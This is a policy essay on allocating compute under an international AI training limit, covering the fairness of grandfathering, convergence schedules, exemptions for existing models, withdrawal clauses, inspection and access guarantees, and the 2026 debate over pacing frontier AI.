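The usual way to calculate each party's share is to take a weighted average:

share = w × past share + (1 − w) × population share

When w is 1, only past use counts. When w is 0, only population counts.

Suppose the world has 100 units of training compute a year. Group A, which contains the frontier states, has 90 of them and 25 percent of the people. Group B has the rest. A treaty caps the total at 80 units and lowers w evenly from 1 to 0 over ten years.

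| Year | w | A's share | A's units | B's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% | 72 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 77% | 61.6 | 18.4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 57.5% | 46 | 34 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 38% | 30.4 | 49.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 25% | 20 | 60 |

The schedule uses population only to set its end point. A treaty could instead aim for equal shares per state or shares based on need, and the arithmetic would be the same.

On the first day, B has to cut its compute from 10 units to 8, although A has 27 times as much per person even after its own cut. B would be back above 10 units within five months, so the harm is small, but a sensible drafter would exempt B from the first cut.

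After the initial drop from 90 units to 72, A loses about 5 units a year. If chips last five years, roughly 14 of its 72 units will wear out in the first year anyway, so A could follow the schedule just by replacing fewer of them. Coal power stations last for forty years, so countries cannot cut emissions as quickly just by not replacing old ones. Raupach and Davis (2014), in *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions*, used almost the same formula to divide the carbon that the world could still emit, but kept the weight fixed. With shares based purely on population, an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C would have required North America to cut emissions by over 15 percent a year, and Africa by 1.4 percent. Raupach and Davis thought a blend of the two rules was the most viable option.

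#### What racing would gain

If A tripled its compute before inspectors measured the baseline, while B added none, A would have 270 of 280 units. Its past share would rise from 90 percent to 96.4 percent. A would start with 77 units under the cap instead of 72, and B would start with 3 instead of 8.

That is a poor return for A, which would have built 180 units to gain 5. B has the stronger reason to race. If B tripled its compute from 10 units to 30 while A stood still, its past share would rise to 25 percent and it would start with 20 units instead of 8. China has about a sixteenth of America's computing power, so its position would be more like B's. If both groups tripled their compute, their shares would not change, and the world would have 300 units of chips instead of 100.

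Averaging the baseline over three years reduces the reward for a last-minute build-up. If A tripled its compute only in the last year, its past share would rise to 93.75 percent, a gain of less than 4 points instead of more than 6. Convergence reduces the reward even more, because the past share no longer counts by year ten. But the extra chips would still exist. After a race, A could own 270 units with permission to use 77, and it could switch on the rest if the treaty collapsed. A treaty that shares out the use of compute therefore also needs rules for surplus hardware.

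### Grandfathering inside schedules that look fair

Early movers can gain much more during a transition than is apparent from the final shares. A 2017 study in *Nature Climate Change* compared countries' climate pledges with several principles of fairness and rated the wealthy EU more favourably than India or China. *Comment on cascading biases against poorer countries* (Kartha, Athanasiou and colleagues, 2018), whose signatories included Caney and Shue, traced part of this result to grandfathering.

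One of the study's five approaches, "Constant Emission Ratio", was grandfathering under another name. It gave the United States nine times as much per person as India. Two others, based on equal shares and on ability to pay, began from current emissions and moved only gradually to those principles. Because global emissions had to fall quickly during the transition, nearly half of the remaining carbon went to countries according to past use. Kartha and colleagues add that the study had no practical need for a slow start, since countries could trade their allocations. The Stockholm Environment Institute reports that a later review of sixteen such studies found ten that were presented as neutral but relied on a narrow set of principles that tended to favour wealthier countries.

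We can run the same check on the compute schedule. Over ten years w averages 0.5, so the schedule allocates half of all compute according to past use, even though it ends with equal shares per person. If the cap also fell evenly to zero over the decade, the fraction would be two-thirds, because most of the compute would be allocated while w was still high. Anyone who proposes a transition should have to publish the fraction of compute it allocates by past use.

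Robiou du Pont, who led the 2017 study, has since reached a similar conclusion about transitions. *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity* (Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues, 2025) shows that pathways starting from current emissions reward countries for past inaction, and reward them more with each update. Suppose A and B renegotiate after five years, when A is at 57.5 percent, and begin a new ten-year schedule from there. Five years later A has 33 units instead of the 20 it originally accepted. If they restart every five years, A's excess keeps halving but never disappears.

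Robiou du Pont and colleagues would give countries their fair allocations immediately. A country that can't cut its own emissions fast enough would pay for cuts elsewhere. For the United States, Canada and Australia, the allocation would fall below zero before 2035. Applied to compute, this would give A 20 units from the first day. The table allows A 72 units at the start, so A would have to rent the other 52 from B to keep running that much. No data centre would have to move, but B would earn money from its share while it learned to use it. The scheme works only if states are willing to trade and the danger is about the same whoever does the training.

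### Dealing with models that already exist

Convergence divides up only new training, so frontier states keep the models they have already trained. In the example, A trains with more compute than B every year until shortly after year six. If we also count the year before the treaty, B's cumulative compute doesn't catch up with A's until year fifteen, five years after the schedule is supposed to have made them equal. Compute is a crude measure of ability, but A's advantage would still outlast the schedule. If the treaty also caps the size of any single training run, B may never be allowed to train a model as large as A's best.

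Climate policy has a similar problem with power stations. Raupach and Davis estimated that existing power stations and other installations would use up about half of the carbon the world could still emit under a 2°C limit if they ran for their normal lives. In North America, Europe and China, these committed emissions exceeded the region's whole allocation when shares were based on population. Such a region has to close plants early, improve them or compensate for their emissions. Owners of exempt AI models have broadly comparable options.

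A sunset date ends the exemption for all old models on a fixed day. It is the simplest rule to write and to check, at least for public services, but owners will ask for more time, as the two smallpox laboratories did repeatedly. The default is therefore crucial, because one veto can preserve the exemption forever if it continues until the parties vote to end it. If it instead ends unless they vote to renew it, the owners have to persuade the others. Either way, the owners shouldn't have a veto over renewal.

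Retirement by age would give each model its own deadline, such as five years after training. Services would then not all stop on the same day, and users could move from one model to the next. But the oldest models would be retired first, and these are generally the weakest and least exclusive. The best model from the last year before the limit would be retired last, and for a while its owner would have even less competition.

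Caps on use leave existing models in place but limit how much computing power may run them, or for what purposes. If running old models counted against A's share, A would have to fit both its services and its training within the same shrinking allowance, so its existing models, which convergence ignores, would at least use up some of that allowance. This works well against commercial advantage but does little about power over other states, since an intelligence agency looking for flaws in a rival's software may need only a small cluster.

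None of these methods can guarantee that a capability is gone, because hidden copies may exist. The advantage could also end by giving latecomers access to the old models at the deadline. For a model that has run safely for years and is no longer far ahead of published ones, that would be better than shutting it down. The sunset clause could require the owner either to shut the model down or to give latecomers access.

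### How the limit itself might end

An exemption matters only while others are under a limit, so the end of the limit needs as much care as the end of the exemption. Finke looked at earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specifies conditions under which it would end because it had succeeded. They mainly set out how an unhappy member can leave.

Finke gives four criteria for a condition that would relax a limit. The condition should track the real risk, be verifiable by states, leave them enough sovereignty that they are willing to sign, and preferably have a precedent. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but is not tied to the actual risk. An expert council might judge safety better, but a government may not accept its verdict. A period without AI accidents is weak evidence that stronger systems would be safe, and someone who wanted the limit to continue could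 deliberately cause an accident.

Because nobody can yet write a good condition, Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose one. If the parties still disagree after five years, they can extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This is reasonable given how little is known, but it doesn't fit well with slow convergence. A ten-year schedule would be half finished when a five-year treaty expired. A would still have 46 of the 80 units then, and 35.6 after a two-year extension. If drafters expect the limit to be short, they have to make the schedule shorter than the limit.

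#### Four months' notice

Finke would also let a state withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He assumes that NATO's members and China have signed but some weaker states have not. In his scenario, a state that has not signed gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a signatory that gave notice when construction began would be free of the limit by about the time the data centre was ready.

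The clause is meant to let signatories stay ahead of a non-signatory. The safety argument is that a careless outsider might otherwise take the lead, and the treaty would have achieved nothing. But the clause also protects a first-mover advantage, and latecomers inside the treaty would have to rely on the same four months' notice. If the United States gave notice at Christmas, Brazil would have until spring to respond. Finke reports that four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements, so most of them give their members longer.

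He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Alternatively, a state with exempt models could be required to give longer notice than the others, unless an international body confirms that an outsider is catching up.

#### Who leads when the limit is lifted

Developers can race at the end of a limit as well as before it starts. Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to expire can spend the last months preparing to expand. Those with the most chips and engineers can prepare best. If the United States still had sixteen times China's computing power when the limit ended, a training run that took one month on all US chips would take sixteen months on all of China's, and most other states could not attempt it. Latecomers would end the halt further behind than before, despite having followed the same rules as everyone else.

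Finke expects states to raise a compute limit in steps, which would give drafters a chance to prevent this. Raising the cap from 1e24 FLOP to about 5e26, the level of Grok 4, would help latecomers more than it would help the owners of Grok 4, who already have such a model. The owners would still benefit, because better algorithms would let them train a stronger model with the same compute. But if the parties paused at that level for a year or two, other states would have time to close much of the gap.

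Finke suggests that if unanimity looks unlikely, a subset of the signatories could decide when to move to the next phase. If that subset were the frontier states, they would have a large stake in the decision, because the owner of the best permitted model loses its protection from competition when the limit is lifted. That owner could sincerely believe that another two years of caution were necessary and also profit from them. Drafters can weaken this conflict of interest by giving the exemption its own deadline, which doesn't move when the parties extend the limit.

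## Winning the consent of states that are barred

Deadlines and cut-off dates matter only if states sign the treaty. If it exempts two frontier states, negotiators have to persuade both of them to stop, and then persuade every other state to accept less than those two keep. Negotiators will probably spend most of their effort on the first task, since either frontier state can wreck the treaty alone. But the offers that win over the United States and China can make other states less willing to sign.

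### How much a frontier state needs in order to sign

Nobody can force a powerful state to join a treaty, so the treaty has to leave that state better off in its own judgment. In *Climate Change Justice* (2010), Eric Posner and David Weisbach made this the first test of any climate deal and called it International Paretianism. They feared that negotiators who also insisted on settling questions of justice would end up with no treaty. A realist about AI can similarly argue that the United States will not sign away its lead, so the choice is between an unequal limit and no limit.

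This argument is often right, but it supports smaller concessions than frontier states tend to ask for. Suppose a limit is worth 50 to a frontier state because it makes a disaster less likely, and giving up its models and its lead would be a loss of 70. The state would refuse a treaty that took everything, but accept one that let it keep anything worth more than 20. If it bargains hard, it may keep all 70, even though slightly more than 20 would have been enough to get its signature.

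The other states can't see these figures, and the frontier state has a strong incentive to say that it needs 60. Some evidence suggests that the United States needs less than its negotiators might claim. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that it can, because it has about nine times China's computing power for AI. That is well below 80,000 Hours' figure of sixteen but still a large lead. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its developers without necessarily needing an agreement with China. If so, a threat to walk away unless the exemption is generous is partly a bluff. But both arguments depend on America's advantage in chips, so they would not reassure a negotiator whom the other states had asked to give up chips.

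What a state needs before it will consent also depends on how much it fears the race. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, the policy writer Aditya Sinha describes a model of a two-sided race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Its inputs are the gap between the sides, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize. For some values of these inputs, the leader pauses while the other side sprints to overtake it. Sinha writes that the trailing side stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not when its supply of chips is cut. The model is simple, but this result suggests that convincing evidence of danger may win more consent than a larger exemption.

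### A reason to sign and a right to demand

Bovens's comparison with the Mafia made the point that a shopkeeper has a good reason to pay protection money, but the gang has no right to it. Knight's defence of moderate grandfathering doesn't rely on a threat to stay out, since a heavy emitter faces the same transition costs whether or not it makes one.

A frontier state that wants a limit has accepted that further development is dangerous, and if it refuses to sign, it will carry on with that development. Because its refusal would expose other states to that danger, it is like a factory owner who wants a payment before he stops poisoning the river. It can't defend itself by saying that it isn't threatening anyone and is only declining to join, as every state may.

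International law does little to protect weaker states from economic pressure to sign a treaty. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one state obtained it by the threat or use of force. The governments that wrote this rule condemned economic pressure in a separate declaration, but did not make it a ground for voiding a treaty. A latecomer that signed the draft by Scher and colleagues only to keep its access to AI chips would therefore be bound by it.

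Whether the exemption is a concession or a right still matters to a drafter, because the two need different clauses. If it is a concession to get a frontier state to sign, it should be no larger than necessary and should shrink when that state no longer needs persuading. The text should also avoid suggesting that the holders deserve it. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is a useful model. Seven states claimed parts of the continent, and others rejected the claims. Article IV neither recognises nor cancels them, and adds that nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen its claim. An AI treaty could likewise provide that keeping a model under the exemption creates no right to keep it once the exemption ends.

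### The dispute of September 2026

Until recently this was mostly a matter for philosophers. On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow the rate at which models improve. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated slowdown could provide that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

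He also wants to widen that lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his demand that Washington stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), in India's Business Standard, reports that he expects such measures to increase the American lead over the next three to five years. China would therefore be slowing down alongside a rival that was trying to put it further behind.

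#### The Chinese response

The Chinese foreign ministry's reply was fairly mild. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for open and inclusive development and warned against confrontation. His colleague Mao Ning had already said in June that AI is not the exclusive domain of major countries, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). A senior security official was blunter, accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that the official made this accusation on the day Amodei's essay appeared.

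The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, directly charged that the plan protects American dominance. Its editorial, quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, accused Amodei of trying to uphold "Washington's monopolistic hegemony" and to exclude China from AI governance. A few days later the newspaper published *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, for which Qi (2026) interviewed Chinese analysts. One of them, Ma Jihua, said that people who are ahead and find it harder to stay ahead naturally want everybody else to slow down.

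Amodei's position on chips makes the charge of monopoly hard to dismiss. But China is not a typical latecomer. Scher and colleagues offer it a veto, and if it accepted, it could no longer credibly complain about monopolies on behalf of countries like Brazil.

#### India, the Gulf and other outsiders

Sinha thinks India ranks third in AI, and points out that every measure for slowing China also slows anyone else competing. Kumari worries that countries outside the two leading powers may have to live with systems shaped by decisions they had no part in. Both wrote in newspapers and do not speak for the Indian government.

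The complaint from the Gulf came from a laboratory. David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs, and estimates that its model is about six months behind the best American ones. He told NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market. Nick Frosst of Cohere, a Canadian developer, said that a blanket slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few companies with the most computing power, money and customers. (Anthropic helps to fund NPR, as the report discloses.)

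African and Latin American governments have mostly addressed access to AI and the capacity to develop it. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, whose members include Brazil, South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia, called for AI governance centred on the United Nations, with access and training for developing countries. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy is about building African skills, data and computing. Neither text deals with a limit on development, and both rest on the assumption that their members will go on catching up. Governments that endorsed these texts would need a very good reason to accept a clause that stops them from catching up.

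#### What supporters of pacing can answer

They first reply that Amodei did not propose a freeze. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and the difference between pacing and a freeze is large for a developer in Bellamy's position.

Suppose the leader's best model scores 100, a follower's scores 94, and both normally gain one point a month, so the follower is six months behind. During a freeze, the follower stays six points behind. If both have to slow to half a point a month at the same time, the gap is still six points, but the follower now needs twelve months to reach the leader's present level. If the speed limit applies only to models that score above 100, the follower reaches 100 after six months, when the leader is at 103. It then stays three points behind, which is still six months at the slower speed.

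A speed limit that begins at a level of capability is therefore much better for followers than one that begins on a date. On these figures, requiring a certificate above some level would not freeze the ranking on the day of adoption if followers could afford the certificate. This answers Sinha's objection that it would, and a treaty could include funding for followers who couldn't afford one.

Some supporters are also asking for very little. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a letter in which 1,224 employees of frontier companies ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Better ways to check compliance would be just as useful for a treaty with no exemption.

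Anthropic offers a different defence in its policy paper, arguing that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it has secured its lead. That may be true if Beijing concludes that it can't win. But Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, shares The Cairo Review's fear that a rival about to fall decisively behind might strike first. The tone of the appeal may matter too. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, thinks it unrealistic to expect China to join talks after calling it a grave danger. He would begin with what both sides stand to lose.

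Anthropic's commercial interest in a slowdown doesn't make the slowdown wrong. Sinha, who is critical of the essay, notes that the Pentagon blacklisted the company in March, which would be unusual if the company had captured its regulators. Amodei is also open about wanting both safety and a lead. But his reason for wanting the lead applies only to China. He fears what an authoritarian government would do with the best models, and that doesn't justify keeping Canada or India behind, as a flat cap on training would.

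### Evidence on what bargainers accept

People still care about a claim after it becomes impossible to honour. Simon Gächter and Arno Riedl showed this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims* (2005). Participants took a general-knowledge quiz, and in each pair the one who did better earned a claim to the larger part of a sum of money. The sum then turned out to be too small to pay both claims, and the two had to agree on how to divide it. The quiz result gave neither of them power to impose a division, but it still affected their opening offers, how much they conceded, how long they bargained and whether they reached agreement.

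In a second paper, *Dividing Justly in Bargaining Problems with Claims* (2006), Gächter and Riedl compared such bargains with the opinions of people who had nothing at stake. Suppose the claims are $20 and $10 but only $24 is available. The impartial judges preferred to divide the money in proportion to the claims, which would give $16 and $8. The bargainers ended up closer to an equal split capped at each person's claim, which would give $14 and $10. The winner's claim still counted when real money was at stake, but for less than outsiders thought fair.

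A limit on AI would similarly disappoint both sides, because frontier states expect to stay ahead, latecomers expect to catch up, and a cap makes it impossible to fully satisfy both. If governments behave at all like the people in the experiment, each side will sincerely feel cheated by an offer that the other finds generous.

Surveys of people who work on climate policy give a more cynical picture. In *On the Importance of Equity in International Climate Policy* (2007), Andreas Lange, Carsten Vogt and Andreas Ziegler reported a worldwide survey that found broad support for making polluters pay while exempting the poorest countries. With Andreas Löschel, they then asked in *On the Self-Interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations* (2010) which rules respondents thought various countries supported. One was the "sovereignty" rule, which cuts every country's emissions by the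 same percentage and so preserves existing shares. Perceived support largely followed each country's costs, so countries seemed to favour the fairness rule that was cheapest for them. In *Do Equity Preferences Matter for Climate Negotiators?* (2010), Astrid Dannenberg, Bodo Sturm and Vogt had people from climate policy play two simple online games, and concluded that national interests explain regional disagreements better than different attitudes to equality do.

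None of this predicts how a state would vote on an AI treaty. In the experiment, two people divided a small sum and neither could accuse the other of cheating in the quiz, whereas China can say that export controls held it back unfairly. The surveys collected personal opinions about carbon from people whose answers had no consequences for them, and at a conference the same people would follow instructions from their capitals. The findings are most useful as a warning that if a frontier state calls an exemption fair, other delegations will assume it chose its principle to suit its interests, and the climate surveys suggest that this assumption will often be correct.

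### Conditions that could be attached to keeping

In the earlier example, a frontier state that kept everything gained 50 from the treaty. The other states could therefore attach conditions that took away almost all of that gain without giving it a reason to leave. Which conditions they should ask for depends on what worries them most and what they could check for themselves.

#### The same rules for new development

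The simplest condition is that the exemption covers only existing models. Any new training run would face the same cap, procedure and inspectors, whoever carried it out. This would end the veto that Scher and colleagues propose for the United States and China, and stop the two from granting each other exceptions. A frontier state would lose the chance to extend its lead but keep what it already has.

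Latecomers would need to see that the holders were complying. Sinha notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not ban underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. He adds that a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. A limit on the speed of self-improvement, which Amodei suggests as one possible agreement with China, would therefore do little to reassure a suspicious latecomer. Limits on the number of chips and on the cables between them are much easier to trust.

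#### Inspectors who don't work for the holder

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection. An AI treaty could reverse this and inspect the exempt states most, since they hold the dangerous models. Amodei's proposal to embed evaluators in AI companies is a start. But Sinha objects that the companies would invite and contract the evaluators and could redact parts of their reports, whereas bank examiners work for the regulator. If the treaty organisation paid the inspectors and recruited some from latecomer states, those states would depend less on a rival's word. The exempt states would worry about spying, but they could reduce that risk by letting inspectors test models on site without copying them.

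#### Limits on use and promises not to attack

A holder could promise never to use an exempt model against another party, but such promises offer little assurance. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 when it seized Crimea.

A promise is more believable if keeping it requires a sacrifice and breaking it is hard. For example, the holder of a model that is good at finding software flaws could promise to report every flaw to the software's makers within, say, thirty days. The holder would lose the chance to exploit those flaws once the makers had issued repairs, and latecomers would get safer software. Intelligence agencies would object strongly, which would help make the promise convincing. The holder could still hide a few flaws, so inspectors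 would want to run the same model on the same software and compare the results.

#### Sharing the benefits

The law of the sea shows how benefit sharing can gain the consent of some states but lose that of others. The 1982 UN convention treats deep seabed minerals as the common heritage of mankind. A company that wants to mine them has to propose an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The International Seabed Authority then keeps one site for itself or for developing countries. Because the company doesn't know which site it will get, it has no reason to include a poor one.

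The convention also obliged mining companies to sell their technology to the Authority. Largely because of such rules, the United States refused to sign and most other industrial countries did not join. In 1994 governments removed that obligation but kept the reserved sites, and many industrial countries then joined, though the United States still has not. This suggests that frontier AI states might agree to set aside computing power or running time for latecomers, but would resist handing over their methods much more strongly.

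Latecomers get better terms when they control something the holders need. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu virus samples to the World Health Organization, because companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 governments agreed on a framework under which vaccine makers promise the organisation a share of their output in a pandemic, usually about a tenth. The Netherlands has comparable leverage over AI through the chipmaking machines it supplies, and Taiwan through its chips. Most African states have very little leverage, so they would do better to negotiate as a group.

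#### A vote on whether the exemption continues

The Toda Peace Institute, replying to a proposal by Amodei, argues that a body with legitimacy beyond a single coalition should have authority over the most dangerous systems. It proposes starting with a process in the UN General Assembly and giving the states most exposed to biological and cyber attacks a central part in setting standards.

Frontier states will not let the General Assembly outvote them on their own models. The fund that helps poor countries carry out the Montreal Protocol has a voting rule that might suit both frontier states and barred ones. Seven rich and seven poor countries govern the fund, and if they have to vote, a decision needs two-thirds overall and a majority in each group. For an AI treaty, the two groups could be the exempt states and the barred states. Each group could then block the other, so the rule would help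 barred states only if the exemption lapsed unless both groups voted to renew it.

### Testing a promise of access

Guaranteed access is the condition frontier states will offer most readily, because it costs little and brings in customers. Its short record is poor, since on 12 June 2026 an American order aimed at foreign users led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. A drafter can test any proposed guarantee by asking what difference it would have made that day.

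| Promise to latecomers | Likely effect in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| The company contracts to keep the service running | None, because the government's order would have overridden the contract |
| The frontier state treats foreign and domestic users alike | Little, because the company cut off Americans too |
| The frontier state gives 90 days' notice of any restriction | Users would have had until 10 September, and the more widely used model returned on 1 July |
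| The frontier state pays for any interruption | Users would have received money but no service |
| A neutral body holds a copy and releases it after a cut-off | Service could have resumed within days, if the body had enough chips |
| The latecomer runs a copy in its own data centre | Service would probably have continued, without updates |

A guarantee of notice looks like the best bargain. It creates no new copies, and it would have prevented nearly all the harm in June. Its weakness is that governments always want an exception. World trade law, for example, lets a state break some promises to protect its essential security, and Washington would surely have called the June order a security measure. A guarantee with that kind of exception would have failed on the one occasion when foreign users needed it. A narrower exception could let a holder suspend access at once only for a particular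 user or a particular dangerous ability, and require the holder to justify the suspension to the treaty body within a week.

Local copies give firmer protection, but each one is another thing for thieves to steal, so they suit older models better than the newest.

### Signs that consent is failing

A state that resents a treaty may stay in it for years, so the parties should watch for discontent before anyone gives notice of withdrawal. The earliest sign is often a reservation, a state's declaration on joining that it doesn't accept part of the text. If twenty latecomers rejected the article on exempt models, the other parties would know that the exemption was resented. Drafters can forbid reservations, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its main articles, but discontented states then object in other ways, by delaying ratification, declaring their chips late, or withholding their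 dues.

Rival blocs are harder to interpret. According to The Korea Times, Xi has called for a framework for AI governance among the countries of the Global South, with China as a pioneer of open-source AI. Ng and Chan (2026) report in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that he made a broader appeal for cooperation at a conference in Shanghai in July. Kumari cites Fortune's figure that Chinese open models made up 41 percent of downloads last year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A group of countries that share free models isn't necessarily a threat to a treaty, and may make the exemption easier to accept. The group becomes a threat if its members trade chips without declaring them, or vote together against every renewal regardless of the evidence on safety.

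Secret programmes are the most serious sign of unfair terms, though they don't always mean the terms were unfair. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which treats every party alike, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. A government may cheat because it wants the weapon or assumes its rival is cheating.

The best evidence of a secret AI programme would probably come from chips and electricity. Since the two longer drafts require parties to declare all but the smallest clusters, a country that had imported 10,000 H100s and declared 2,000 would have to explain where the other 8,000 were. They might belong to thousands of schools and small firms that each own a few, or someone might have divided a large cluster on paper to avoid declaring it.

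Researchers' publishing habits may reveal less than they used to. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer published papers on nuclear fission. He guessed that American physicists were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The two longer draft treaties forbid publishing banned research, so under either one, silence would not distinguish a secret laboratory from an honest one. Inspectors would have to ask the scientists what they were working on.
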